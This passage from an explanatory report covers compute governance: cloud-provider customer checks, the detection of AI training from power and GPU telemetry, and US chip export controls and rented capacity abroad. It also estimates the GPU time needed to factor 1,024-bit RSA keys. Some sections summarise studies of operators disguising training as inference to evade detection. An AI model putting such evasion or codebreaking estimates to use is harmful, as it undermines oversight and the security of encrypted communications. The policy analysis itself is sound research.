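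AI researchers at Google and Meta share their companies' chips with the rest of the business. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud division. Recommendation systems used about half of Meta's in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Google DeepMind may therefore have had no more computing power than OpenAI, although Google as a whole owned nearly three times as much as OpenAI used.

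### What governments have

National laboratories publish the size and speed of their main computers. The largest public-sector machine that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. According to Epoch AI, it had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the largest known industrial cluster.

That comparison puts El Capitan at a disadvantage, because the machine is mainly used for 64-bit simulation. But companies are also building faster. The total computing power of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.8 for public ones. At those rates, the ratio of private to public computing power grows by half every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the electrical power its computers can draw, has doubled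 every ten months.

A public laboratory could break a 1,024-bit key with less computing capacity than AI companies have. El Capitan has less than a quarter of Colossus 1's 300,000 H100 equivalents, or fewer than 75,000. With 50,000, it could do 900 GPU-years of work in about a week, if its chips were as efficient at factoring and somebody adapted the software to them. Here too the obstacle is permission, because the laboratory would have to put its weapons simulations aside during that time.

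Much less is known about the computing capacity of the agencies with the best reason to break keys. The US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, collect foreign communications and employ many mathematicians to decipher them. Neither publishes how many GPUs it has or how it uses them. The US government releases its total intelligence budget each year but not how much each agency spends on computers.

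At the earlier estimate of $104,000 per GPU, including the data centre, such an agency could buy about 9,600 GPUs for $1 billion. They could do the work for a 1,024-bit key in about five weeks and would fit in a 20-megawatt data centre. OpenAI's data centres used 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, so a 20-megawatt building would not stand out.

Public data on chip sales would not reveal the purchase either. If the GPUs were GB200s, they would equal about 24,000 H100s, or 0.1% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. The uncertainty range in Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs alone spans 1.4 million H100 equivalents, more than fifty times as much. Epoch AI also lists a significant minority of the world's chips as "Other" because it doesn't know exactly who owns them.

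An agency could rent GPUs from a cloud company, and Epoch's data would then count them as the cloud company's. It could also have built special-purpose factoring machines like those cryptographers were proposing in the early 2000s. These machines wouldn't appear in any count of GPUs.

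## What can cloud providers see, and what must they check?

A cloud provider knows who pays for its GPUs, which ones the customer uses and for how long. It can sometimes work out whether the customer is training an AI model, but it normally can't read the customer's program or data. The United States has no general rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 and never finished it. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and in practice it makes some data centres find out whether a customer belongs to a Chinese company.

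### Why computing power attracts regulators

Compute governance means overseeing AI, or other powerful computing, by controlling or monitoring the hardware it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for it. AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, but a GPU is a physical object that a government can count, inspect or withhold.

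Sastry and colleagues identify four useful properties of computing power. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of electricity. It is excludable, which means whoever controls the chips can stop others from using them. It is quantifiable, because people can measure and report how much computing a job used. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating the design of AI chips, their manufacture and the production of the machines that print the finest circuits.

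These properties apply more to the industry as a whole than to a single job. A large data centre is easy to find, but Weis's factoring run probably used only about 1% of Anthropic's GPUs. Measuring a job is also harder than counting chips, because a chip's speed depends on the kind of arithmetic. The B300 suits AI but is about 30 times slower than the older B200 at 64-bit work. Few companies make the chips, but 323 were renting them out in September 2026, so a customer whom one provider turns away can try many others, at least when there is no shortage.

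According to Sastry and colleagues, governments could use computing power to see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. Their examples range from compulsory reports on large training runs to an international register of AI chips. The 19 contributors disagree about which of these would be desirable. They also warn that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power required for a given result, and that some small, specialised models could be dangerous despite using little of it. The first safeguard they recommend is to exclude small-scale AI and all non-AI computing from these measures.

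### Proposed jobs for cloud providers

Governments already use private companies as intermediaries. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for companies that supply computing power, giving them four roles.

Suppose a company rents 10,000 GPUs from a cloud provider to train a model. As a securer, the provider would protect the model from theft. As a record keeper, it would log how much computing the company used. As a verifier, it would check the company's identity and whether its reports to the government match the log. As an enforcer, it would refuse or cut off a customer that broke the rules. Securing and record keeping are close to what providers already do for security and billing. Enforcement is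 a much bigger step, because a mistake could stop a lawful project halfway through.

Heim and colleagues count a company as a provider even if it supplies computing power only to its own staff. Otherwise the rules would not cover much of the most powerful computing, since Google and Meta train models on chips they own. Weis was an employee, not a customer, so the government would have learned nothing new from an ordinary identity check. For internal work, a useful record would show what the company ran and who approved it, and someone outside the company would have to check it.

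Later proposals differ mostly in how much they would require of providers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments be able to halt advanced AI development. It would require providers to log all access under verified identities, refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified, and let regulators inspect their logs and systems.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a lighter scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. The provider only has to add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a compute threshold, the amount at which a legal duty begins. If the threshold were 10 million GPU-hours, with a warning at half of it, a customer using 10,000 GPUs would trigger the warning after about three weeks. The provider would not look at any code or data.

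A provider can count only the computing in its own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names this as the main weakness of provider data. The data doesn't cover machines that organisations keep on their own premises, and nobody combines it across providers. Large customers often use several providers for ordinary business reasons. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and the owner of Colossus 1, so none of the three could calculate Anthropic's total computing use from its own records.

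Much of the criticism of provider oversight in 2026 concerns inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews arguments that such oversight is necessary but insufficient. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own machines or through any of hundreds of small providers. Monitoring the largest cloud providers would therefore show who trains the biggest models but miss many of the people who use them.

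### What a provider knows about a job

To send a correct bill and keep its machines working, a provider has to collect a good deal of information:

| Information | Usual source | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Account and payment details | Whether the payer is the real user |
| Location | Address of the data centre, and the internet address the customer connects from | Where the user is |
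| Number and type of chips | The order | What the chips calculate |
| Duration | The bill | How long the chips were busy |
| Network traffic | Network equipment | What the data contains, if the customer encrypts it |
| Power | Meters on machines or racks | Which program causes the demand |
| Utilisation | Readings from the chips, where the provider has access | Whether a busy chip is doing much arithmetic |

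A provider can calculate an upper limit on the size of a job from the type and number of GPUs ordered and how long the customer uses them. A thousand H100s running for ten days provide 240,000 GPU-hours. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so together they can do at most about 8.6 × 10²³. At 40% utilisation, they would do about 3.5 × 10²³. But the provider doesn't know what kind of arithmetic the customer uses, and the limit would be about twice as high for 8-bit operations.

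A cloud provider may know who pays for its machines but not who uses them. When Microsoft rents out machines that belong to a smaller cloud company, the smaller company may know only that Microsoft is using them. The 2024 US proposal tried to address this by extending its checks to foreign resellers. Even so, when computing is sold through a chain of resellers, one company has the customer's details and another has the power and network readings.

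Network traffic helps a provider narrow down the kind of work. If a thousand GPUs are constantly exchanging data, the provider can fairly safely rule out work that splits into independent tasks, such as a prime search or drug screening, but it needs other evidence to tell AI training from a climate simulation.

Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably recognise large AI training runs and measure their size using data they mostly already have. Answering more detailed questions, such as what data a model trained on or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, requires access to the customer's code and data. Providers usually promise in their contracts not to look at these, and customers often encrypt what they store.

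Cloud providers may also be unable to get some of the simpler readings. Many customers rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that this arrangement hides low-level signals and can prevent an observer from telling which customer's work produced them. Where a virtual machine controls a whole GPU directly, the chip's readings may go to the customer's software instead of the provider's.

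Confidential computing further limits what a provider can see. On an ordinary machine, data sits unencrypted in memory while a program uses it, and an administrator with enough control could copy it. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the data in a protected area and encrypts it whenever it leaves, using a key the provider doesn't have. A hospital could then analyse patient records on a rented machine without trusting the provider's staff.

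The provider would still know who paid, how many chips they used and for how long, and how much power the machines drew. It could no longer look inside a suspicious job, even with a court order.

The same hardware could let customers choose to reveal more about their work. The processor can sign a statement that identifies the program it has loaded. If a regulator approved a program that tests a model for dangerous abilities, a developer could use the signed statement to prove that it ran that program, without handing over the model. Heim and colleagues think providers might eventually offer this, but say it needs more research. It would also work only with developers who want to provide such proof.

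### Recognising work from power and other signals

A training program repeats a cycle many thousands of times. It processes a batch of data, calculates how to improve the model, and updates the parameters. Each stage uses the chip differently, so the chip's power draw rises and falls in a pattern.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electric current with a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable. They recorded 930 five-second traces, at 10 million readings a second, from 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. They tested it on models that were not in its training data, so the result did not depend on memorising each model's pattern.

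The step that updates the parameters was especially easy to recognise. Most of the AI signal lay below 20 kilohertz, or 20,000 cycles a second. Recording frequencies up to that limit takes at least 40,000 readings a second, far more than ordinary monitoring software collects. A provider using this method would have to install new sensors.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested whether an operator could disguise training as inference, recording another 680 traces across four strategies. For three of the four, a detector fitted to traces from the other strategies, but not the one being tested, caught training at least 99% of the time. That is encouraging for regulators, but a real operator could use strategies that researchers had not thought of.

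A lower-overhead approach uses readings that software can already get from a GPU. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier built from more than 1,400 labelled records totalling over 100 hours, or about four minutes per record. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. It detects only whether a GPU is being used for training, so it should classify a climate simulation, a factoring run and a chatbot serving customers all as "not training".

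*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a large training run in a whole data centre's electricity use, which an inspector could measure without touching a computer. Its model adds up three kinds of work:

total AI power = main training run + smaller training runs + fine-tuning jobs

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. The smaller runs repeat at rates similar to the main run's, so the inspector can mistake their patterns for the main run's pattern. The model of the data centre also includes a comparison case in which inference replaces the main run. Inference has the same share of peak power as the main run but draws less on average.

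That comparison suits a treaty that restricts training, but it doesn't show whether the method could distinguish training from scientific computing. A climate model also repeats the same calculation at every time step, so a large one might produce a regular pattern too.

Of the three studies, only the Rogowski-probe study separates AI from other computing, and it puts all other computing in one category. A regulator could use its method to find AI training, but someone looking for codebreaking would learn only that a job was not AI, which is also true of most jobs on a national supercomputer.

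When large training runs are rare, even a small error rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a provider screens 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are large training runs, and its classifier identifies both training runs and other jobs correctly 97% of the time. It would correctly flag 97 training runs and wrongly flag 297 other jobs, so about three quarters of the flags would be mistakes. Measuring each job repeatedly would remove some of these mistakes, but not those caused by programs that always resemble training.

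How much the mistakes matter depends on how flags are handled. If each flag leads to a phone call, 297 calls are a nuisance. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* raises the possibility of classifying all work in a country and automatically restricting the chips' performance to enforce the rules. In that case, a mistake could slow down a weather forecast.

Harmful uses of finished models would be even harder to recognise. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses whether a provider could notice someone using an unusual amount of inference to search for weaknesses in software. It suggests that the amount probably wouldn't stay unusual enough to stand out. This seems right, because companies now run large teams of AI agents for ordinary programming.

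### What the law requires in December 2026

The US proposal began with an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. It required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and keep records about them, according to the law firm Steptoe. The concern at the time was cyberattacks launched from rented American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a second concern, the training of powerful AI models.

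The department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. According to Blank Rome, another law firm, it has three parts. Providers and their foreign resellers would have to run a customer identification programme like a bank's. They would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also restrict or ban access for particular foreign customers or countries.

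The rule would have covered far more than GPU rental, including services whose users will mostly never need a GPU. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule's definition of cloud infrastructure included services that store copies of web pages close to readers and services that look up web addresses.

Digital Policy Alert's page tracking the proposal, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, records no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but not his own earlier order, which the proposal also relies on. Biden's order only told the department to propose identity checks, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as having imposed them and set a precedent. No cloud provider has therefore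 ever had to follow this rule.

Since then, the US government has mostly added customer checks to its export controls on chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, it was a warning sign if a cloud provider was helping to train certain AI models for a company based in a country not on an approved list (reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*). The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026.

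A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January sets conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. One condition is that the buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. This requirement applies only to buyers who receive chips under such a licence.

The rule of 19 November 2026 affects more data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an export licence for advanced chips if the parties know that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or are owned by companies based there. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule is in force, but the department is accepting comments until 19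 January 2027 and could revise it.

A data centre can't follow that rule without knowing who ultimately owns its large customers, so Morrison Foerster advises operators to review how they investigate these customers. But the rule doesn't create a general register of customers, and it doesn't help identify an American company or a person in France who rents a thousand GPUs.

*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill in June, which would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

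European cloud providers' legal duties mainly concern security and content. The EU's NIS2 directive requires them to manage security risks and report serious incidents, as do the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 for larger providers. The EU's data-protection law, GDPR, limits how they collect and use personal data. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to those who develop, sell or use AI systems, rather than to companies that rent out GPUs. None of these laws requires a provider to identify everyone who rents a GPU.

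China has stricter identity rules. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access and domain registration. Alibaba Cloud asks customers to complete real-name registration before using its servers in mainland China. Registration gives the authorities a name for each account, but it doesn't check what the account computes.

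| Measure | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification rule (January 2024) | Identify foreign customers and report their large AI training runs | Proposed, never made final |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Included a warning sign for providers that help foreign companies train models | Mostly rescinded |
| US rule on licensed chip sales to China (January 2026) | Buyers must prevent unauthorised remote use | In force |
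| US Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Would allow voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Bill |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Licences for chips that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned and certain other customers | In force, open to comment |
| EU's NIS2 and UK's 2018 regulations | Manage security risks and report incidents | In force |
| China's Cybersecurity Law (2017) | Obtain real identities for many online services | In force |

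### Privacy, secrecy and the cost of checking

Supporters of customer checks can point out that a provider already has most of the information it would need. If someone misused a large cluster, a verified name would give investigators somewhere to start. When the department published its proposal, Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, presented it as a way to address specific risks while leaving other business alone. SC Magazine also quotes industry support for identity checks by AI infrastructure providers.

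The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, made the most detailed case against the proposal to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. It argued that providers would have to check every customer to find out which ones are foreign, and that the proposal defined cloud infrastructure so loosely that people might have to prove their identity to start a blog. It also argued that customers would leave American providers for foreign ones.

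The department estimated that checking one customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which large banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days. For a provider with a million customers, the total would be $39 million by the department's estimate and between $500 million and $4.5 billion by the banks' figures. The banks' reviews probably involved complicated companies, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of checking one person's passport, though they may be a good guide for a foreign company with several layers of owners.

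Either price is small compared with the cost of a large computation. At Lu's price, renting the GPU time for RSA-896 would cost $0.9 million, and a $4,500 review would add 0.5%. But breaking a 512-bit RSA key on Amazon cost $75 in 2015, and even a $39 check would have added about 50%. The price of checks is therefore a good argument against checking every customer, but only a weak one if the checks are limited to those who rent a thousand GPUs. A delay of a month or more could be worse than the fee for someone who needs a cluster next week.

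The strongest evidence against the proposal is a 2023 finding by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee that checking foreign customers' identities was unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies. People planning a crime are the most likely to lie about who they are. But the committee was considering abuse of internet infrastructure in general, for which an attacker may need only one cheap server. A customer who wants thousands of linked GPUs and has to negotiate a contract for them is easier to investigate.

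Microsoft took a position between the two. It asked the department to drop data collection that the company called "burdensome and ineffective" and concentrate on what would be most useful (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft has an obvious interest in collecting less, but Heim and colleagues also favour a narrow system, covering only customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They expect this to have little effect on competition.

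With a limit that high, the checks would also reveal less new information, because providers already know their biggest customers well. They negotiate long contracts with them and care whether they can pay. The main benefit would be that every provider kept the same records and the government could ask for them. A lower limit would catch more people whom the provider doesn't already know, but it would create more paperwork for small companies and laboratories.

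Privacy objections are strongest when providers monitor more than billing data, which might show that a company used 240,000 GPU-hours but reveals little about any individual. The questions people ask a chatbot reveal a great deal about them, and *Beyond Training* argues that this makes oversight of inference more intrusive than oversight of training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considered customer checks incompatible with other rules, including privacy law. Automated tools could limit what a provider's staff see, but the same paper questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or affordable.

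Records of computing use can reveal company secrets. A competitor who saw a sudden rise in a company's chip-hours could infer that it was training a new model, and Anthropic's prospectus already warns that suppliers may learn about the company's business this way. A government database with the same figures for every AI company would be a valuable target for spies. Sastry and colleagues list such leaks among the risks of compute governance, along with giving too much power to whoever controls access to computing.

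The burden of a customer check on academic researchers depends on how they get computing time. Those who apply to use a public supercomputer already give their name, their purpose and an estimate of how much time they need, then wait for experts to review the proposal. The check would require less than that. It would be a bigger change for a student who rents eight GPUs for a weekend, or for a scientist abroad whose university has no account with an American provider.

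Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting non-AI scientific computing altogether, but a provider can't exempt a thousand-GPU climate simulation without knowing that it is one. The provider must either take the customer's word or monitor the job closely enough to check. A rule based only on the size of the order would avoid that choice, but it would also apply to scientific jobs such as climate simulations.

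## Do chip export controls hold when chips can be rented abroad?

Until November 2026, US export controls restricted who could receive advanced chips but mostly left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in Malaysia or Thailand. A new rule now requires a licence when a data centre supplies a Chinese company with more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. The rule may hinder the training of large AI models, but it would not stop China from factoring a number like RSA-896, and probably not from breaking a 1,024-bit key, because Chinese companies already own far more GPUs than either task requires.

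### Why renting was not an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. A company needs one to ship an H100 chip to Beijing, but a customer in Beijing can run a program on chips in a Kuala Lumpur data centre and download the results without receiving any hardware.

BIS advised in 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software, which foreigners could use on an American server as long as they could not download it.

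When BIS gave this advice, few people rented thousands of linked processors. By 2026 the same reasoning applied to clusters large enough to train a leading AI model.

### From the 2022 controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exporting chips to China if they were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with each other. These included NVIDIA's A100 and H100. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and so fell outside the controls.

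A second set of rules in October 2023 dropped the connection-speed test, which brought those chips under control too. The rules also covered companies based in China wherever they operated, so a Chinese company now needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could still buy them and rent them to the Chinese company.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made this harder by requiring licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. BIS dropped the rule in May 2025 and issued guidance warning that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that chips would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Chinese companies could still have ordinary commercial chatbots trained on these chips.

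BIS did not replace the Diffusion Rule for 18 months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted NVIDIA chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

The US government also changed its policy on direct sales. In April 2025 it blocked NVIDIA's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, and that summer it allowed sales again. In December 2025 President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the January 2026 licensing rule put this into effect case by case. So by 2026 a Chinese company could get some good chips legally at home, but could get the newest ones only by renting or smuggling them.

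### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips themselves, through the licences described in the previous section, and still does not treat renting as an export. The licences cover both exports and transfers within a foreign country, but only when a data centre supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

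The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200 does 4,500 trillion, so its TPP is 36,000. A data centre can therefore supply a Chinese company with about 760 H100s or 330 B200s before reaching the limit.

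Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share their work and data as one system. The rule also covers changes of use. If the operator of a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai, it needs a licence at that point.

Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. This could be a large gap, because the same GPUs can train a language model, and someone would have to notice that their use had changed.

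A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of smuggling unusually high. US-based companies are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

BIS has limited power over a foreign data centre that already has its chips. If the data centre keeps serving large Chinese customers without a licence, it risks "future export restrictions" under the rule. That risk matters more to an owner who wants to buy NVIDIA's next generation of chips than to one who already has all the chips it needs. BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

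The legal position of older rentals is in dispute. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's statements about them as "significant but contestable".

### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, argued that controls on physical shipments still let China reach American technology through the cloud (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The House has passed the bill, but it was not law as of early December 2026.

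The Chip Security Act deals mainly with smuggling. It would require some way to check where advanced chips are, such as inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a GPU that replies to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it and can't be in China.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that NVIDIA, which belongs to the association, privately told him it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

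Tracking would not expose a rental, because a rented chip is exactly where its owner said it would be.

Congress may soon pass three export-control bills, which Senator Tim Scott cleared on 3 December to join the annual defence bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That bill's sponsor, Jim Banks, says the package also contains measures from Senators McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts (IANS 2026, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*). Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, so that act is probably one of the three.

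### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

Several cases are public, though most of the details come from journalists' sources rather than official records:

| Chinese user | Country | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed AI developer | Malaysia | About 300 servers, or 2,400 GPUs at eight per server | The Wall Street Journal, June 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell GPUs | The Wall Street Journal, November 2025 |
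| Tencent | Japan | Much of a site with about 15,000 Blackwell GPUs | Financial Times, December 2025 |
| Customers of Megaspeed | Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia | $7–12 billion of NVIDIA chip deals | The Information and CyberScoop, November 2026 |

In the first case, engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much training data over the internet would have taken too long. Each site in the first three rows would exceed the new limit if one Chinese company used all the GPUs there. If the 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are as fast as B200s, they total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit.

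Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is the largest case and the hardest to interpret. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a former executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals with NVIDIA. A headline published with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts the chip sales to China at over $7 billion. The two figures may count different things.

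US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China itself, which would be smuggling. Tang reports that Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and that Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported. Megaspeed says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls.

### Rented, smuggled and domestic chips

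No public estimate covers all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Megaspeed's purchases give a rough idea of the possible scale. At the earlier estimate of $60,000 for a B200 and its share of the server and network, $7 billion would buy about 117,000 GPUs and $12 billion would buy 200,000. These would match the 8-bit speed of roughly 270,000 to 450,000 H100s. The true number could be much lower if some of the deals fell through or were for older chips.

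Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. The range is wide because they had to rely on scattered evidence, such as press reports. As for domestic chips, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

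Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own the equivalent of about a million H100s, including Huawei's chips but not smuggled or rented ones.

| Source of computing power | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own | About 1 million H100 equivalents | End of 2025 |
| Huawei's production (partly included above) | Up to 200,000 chips | 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 2024 |
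| Megaspeed's purchases, if all B200s | 270,000–450,000 H100 equivalents | Up to November 2026 |

The rows can't be added together, since they cover different periods and some of Megaspeed's chips may belong under smuggling. They suggest that renting was at least as important as smuggling. If one company's customers could rent the equivalent of a quarter or more of the chips Chinese companies owned, controlling shipments alone left a lot of computing power unrestricted.

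### Leverage or loophole?

Supporters of renting argue that it keeps the chips outside China, so a government can inspect them and the owner can cut off a customer. A chip sold to a Chinese company will work for years whatever it is used for. Chinese developers who can rent NVIDIA's chips also have less reason to help Huawei improve its own.

Opponents reply that a developer rents chips to get a trained model, and that once it has downloaded the model, ending the rental does not take the model away. Representative Josh Gottheimer said China was "simply renting what they can't buy" when he introduced a bill on cloud reporting in June, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that he said China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce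 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The Megaspeed case supports both sides. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. By June 2025 NVIDIA had stopped selling to it, and American agents had made on-site checks with Singapore's police, which would have been nearly impossible at a data centre in Beijing. But more than a year later, governments were still trying to find out where some of the servers had gone. AsiaOne reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not done so. Officials who can end access may still decide against it for diplomatic reasons.

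Renting out chips therefore seems to have given the United States more control than selling them to China would have, but the US used little of that control until November 2026.

The deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing data centres will be a useful test. If Chinese developers lose their rented clusters and their next models arrive late, that will support both the opponents of renting, who say it supplied what the controls were meant to deny, and its supporters, who say the access could be revoked. If the same developers return through companies with different names, renting gave less leverage than its supporters claimed. If they lose the clusters but their progress does not slow, rented chips mattered less than either side thought. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expects the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would. China's Commerce Ministry has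 threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Outsiders have to estimate rented capacity from leaked contracts, so better figures would help. Two US senators proposed in August that the US government report each year on China's chips, data centres and computing capacity, and on its attempts to evade the controls (IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026)). The main report would be unclassified.

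### Could the controls prevent a codebreaking run?

The next table compares the 30 GPU-years that Weis used for RSA-896, and the 900 estimated for a 1,024-bit key, with the GPUs that a restricted state might get. It assumes that each GPU factors as fast as the ones Weis used.

| GPUs available | Time for 30 GPU-years | Time for 900 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 330 B200s, rented just below the new limit | 33 days | 2.7 years |
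| 760 H100s, rented just below the new limit | 14 days | 14 months |
| 1,000 smuggled GPUs | 11 days | 11 months |
| 10,000 GPUs at home | 26 hours | 33 days |

Ten thousand GPUs is about 1% of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Many of those chips are made by Huawei. A Chinese agency would therefore have to adapt the software to them or borrow NVIDIA chips from a company, and the government could presumably arrange either.

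The older chips that China imported legally would also work. The slower connections of the A800 and H800 would slow the linear algebra somewhat but barely affect the sieving. Even gaming cards might be enough for the sieving. In Januszewski and Heinrichs' tests, an RTX 5070 Ti, which is below the performance limit in the export rules, was about 60% as fast as an H100 at factoring a 100-digit number. At that ratio, 1,500 of these cards would do the work of 900 H100s. Factoring a 1,024-bit key takes much more memory than factoring a 100-digit number, so the real ratio would probably be worse, but an agency could buy several times as many cards without breaking any rule.

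China could also make its own chips. The purpose-built factoring machines that cryptographers described around 2004 relied on the manufacturing methods of the time, which Chinese factories surpassed long ago.

Export controls could at most slightly delay a 900 GPU-year run by China. If China has not already broken 1,024-bit keys, it probably lacked the software or had better uses for the machines.

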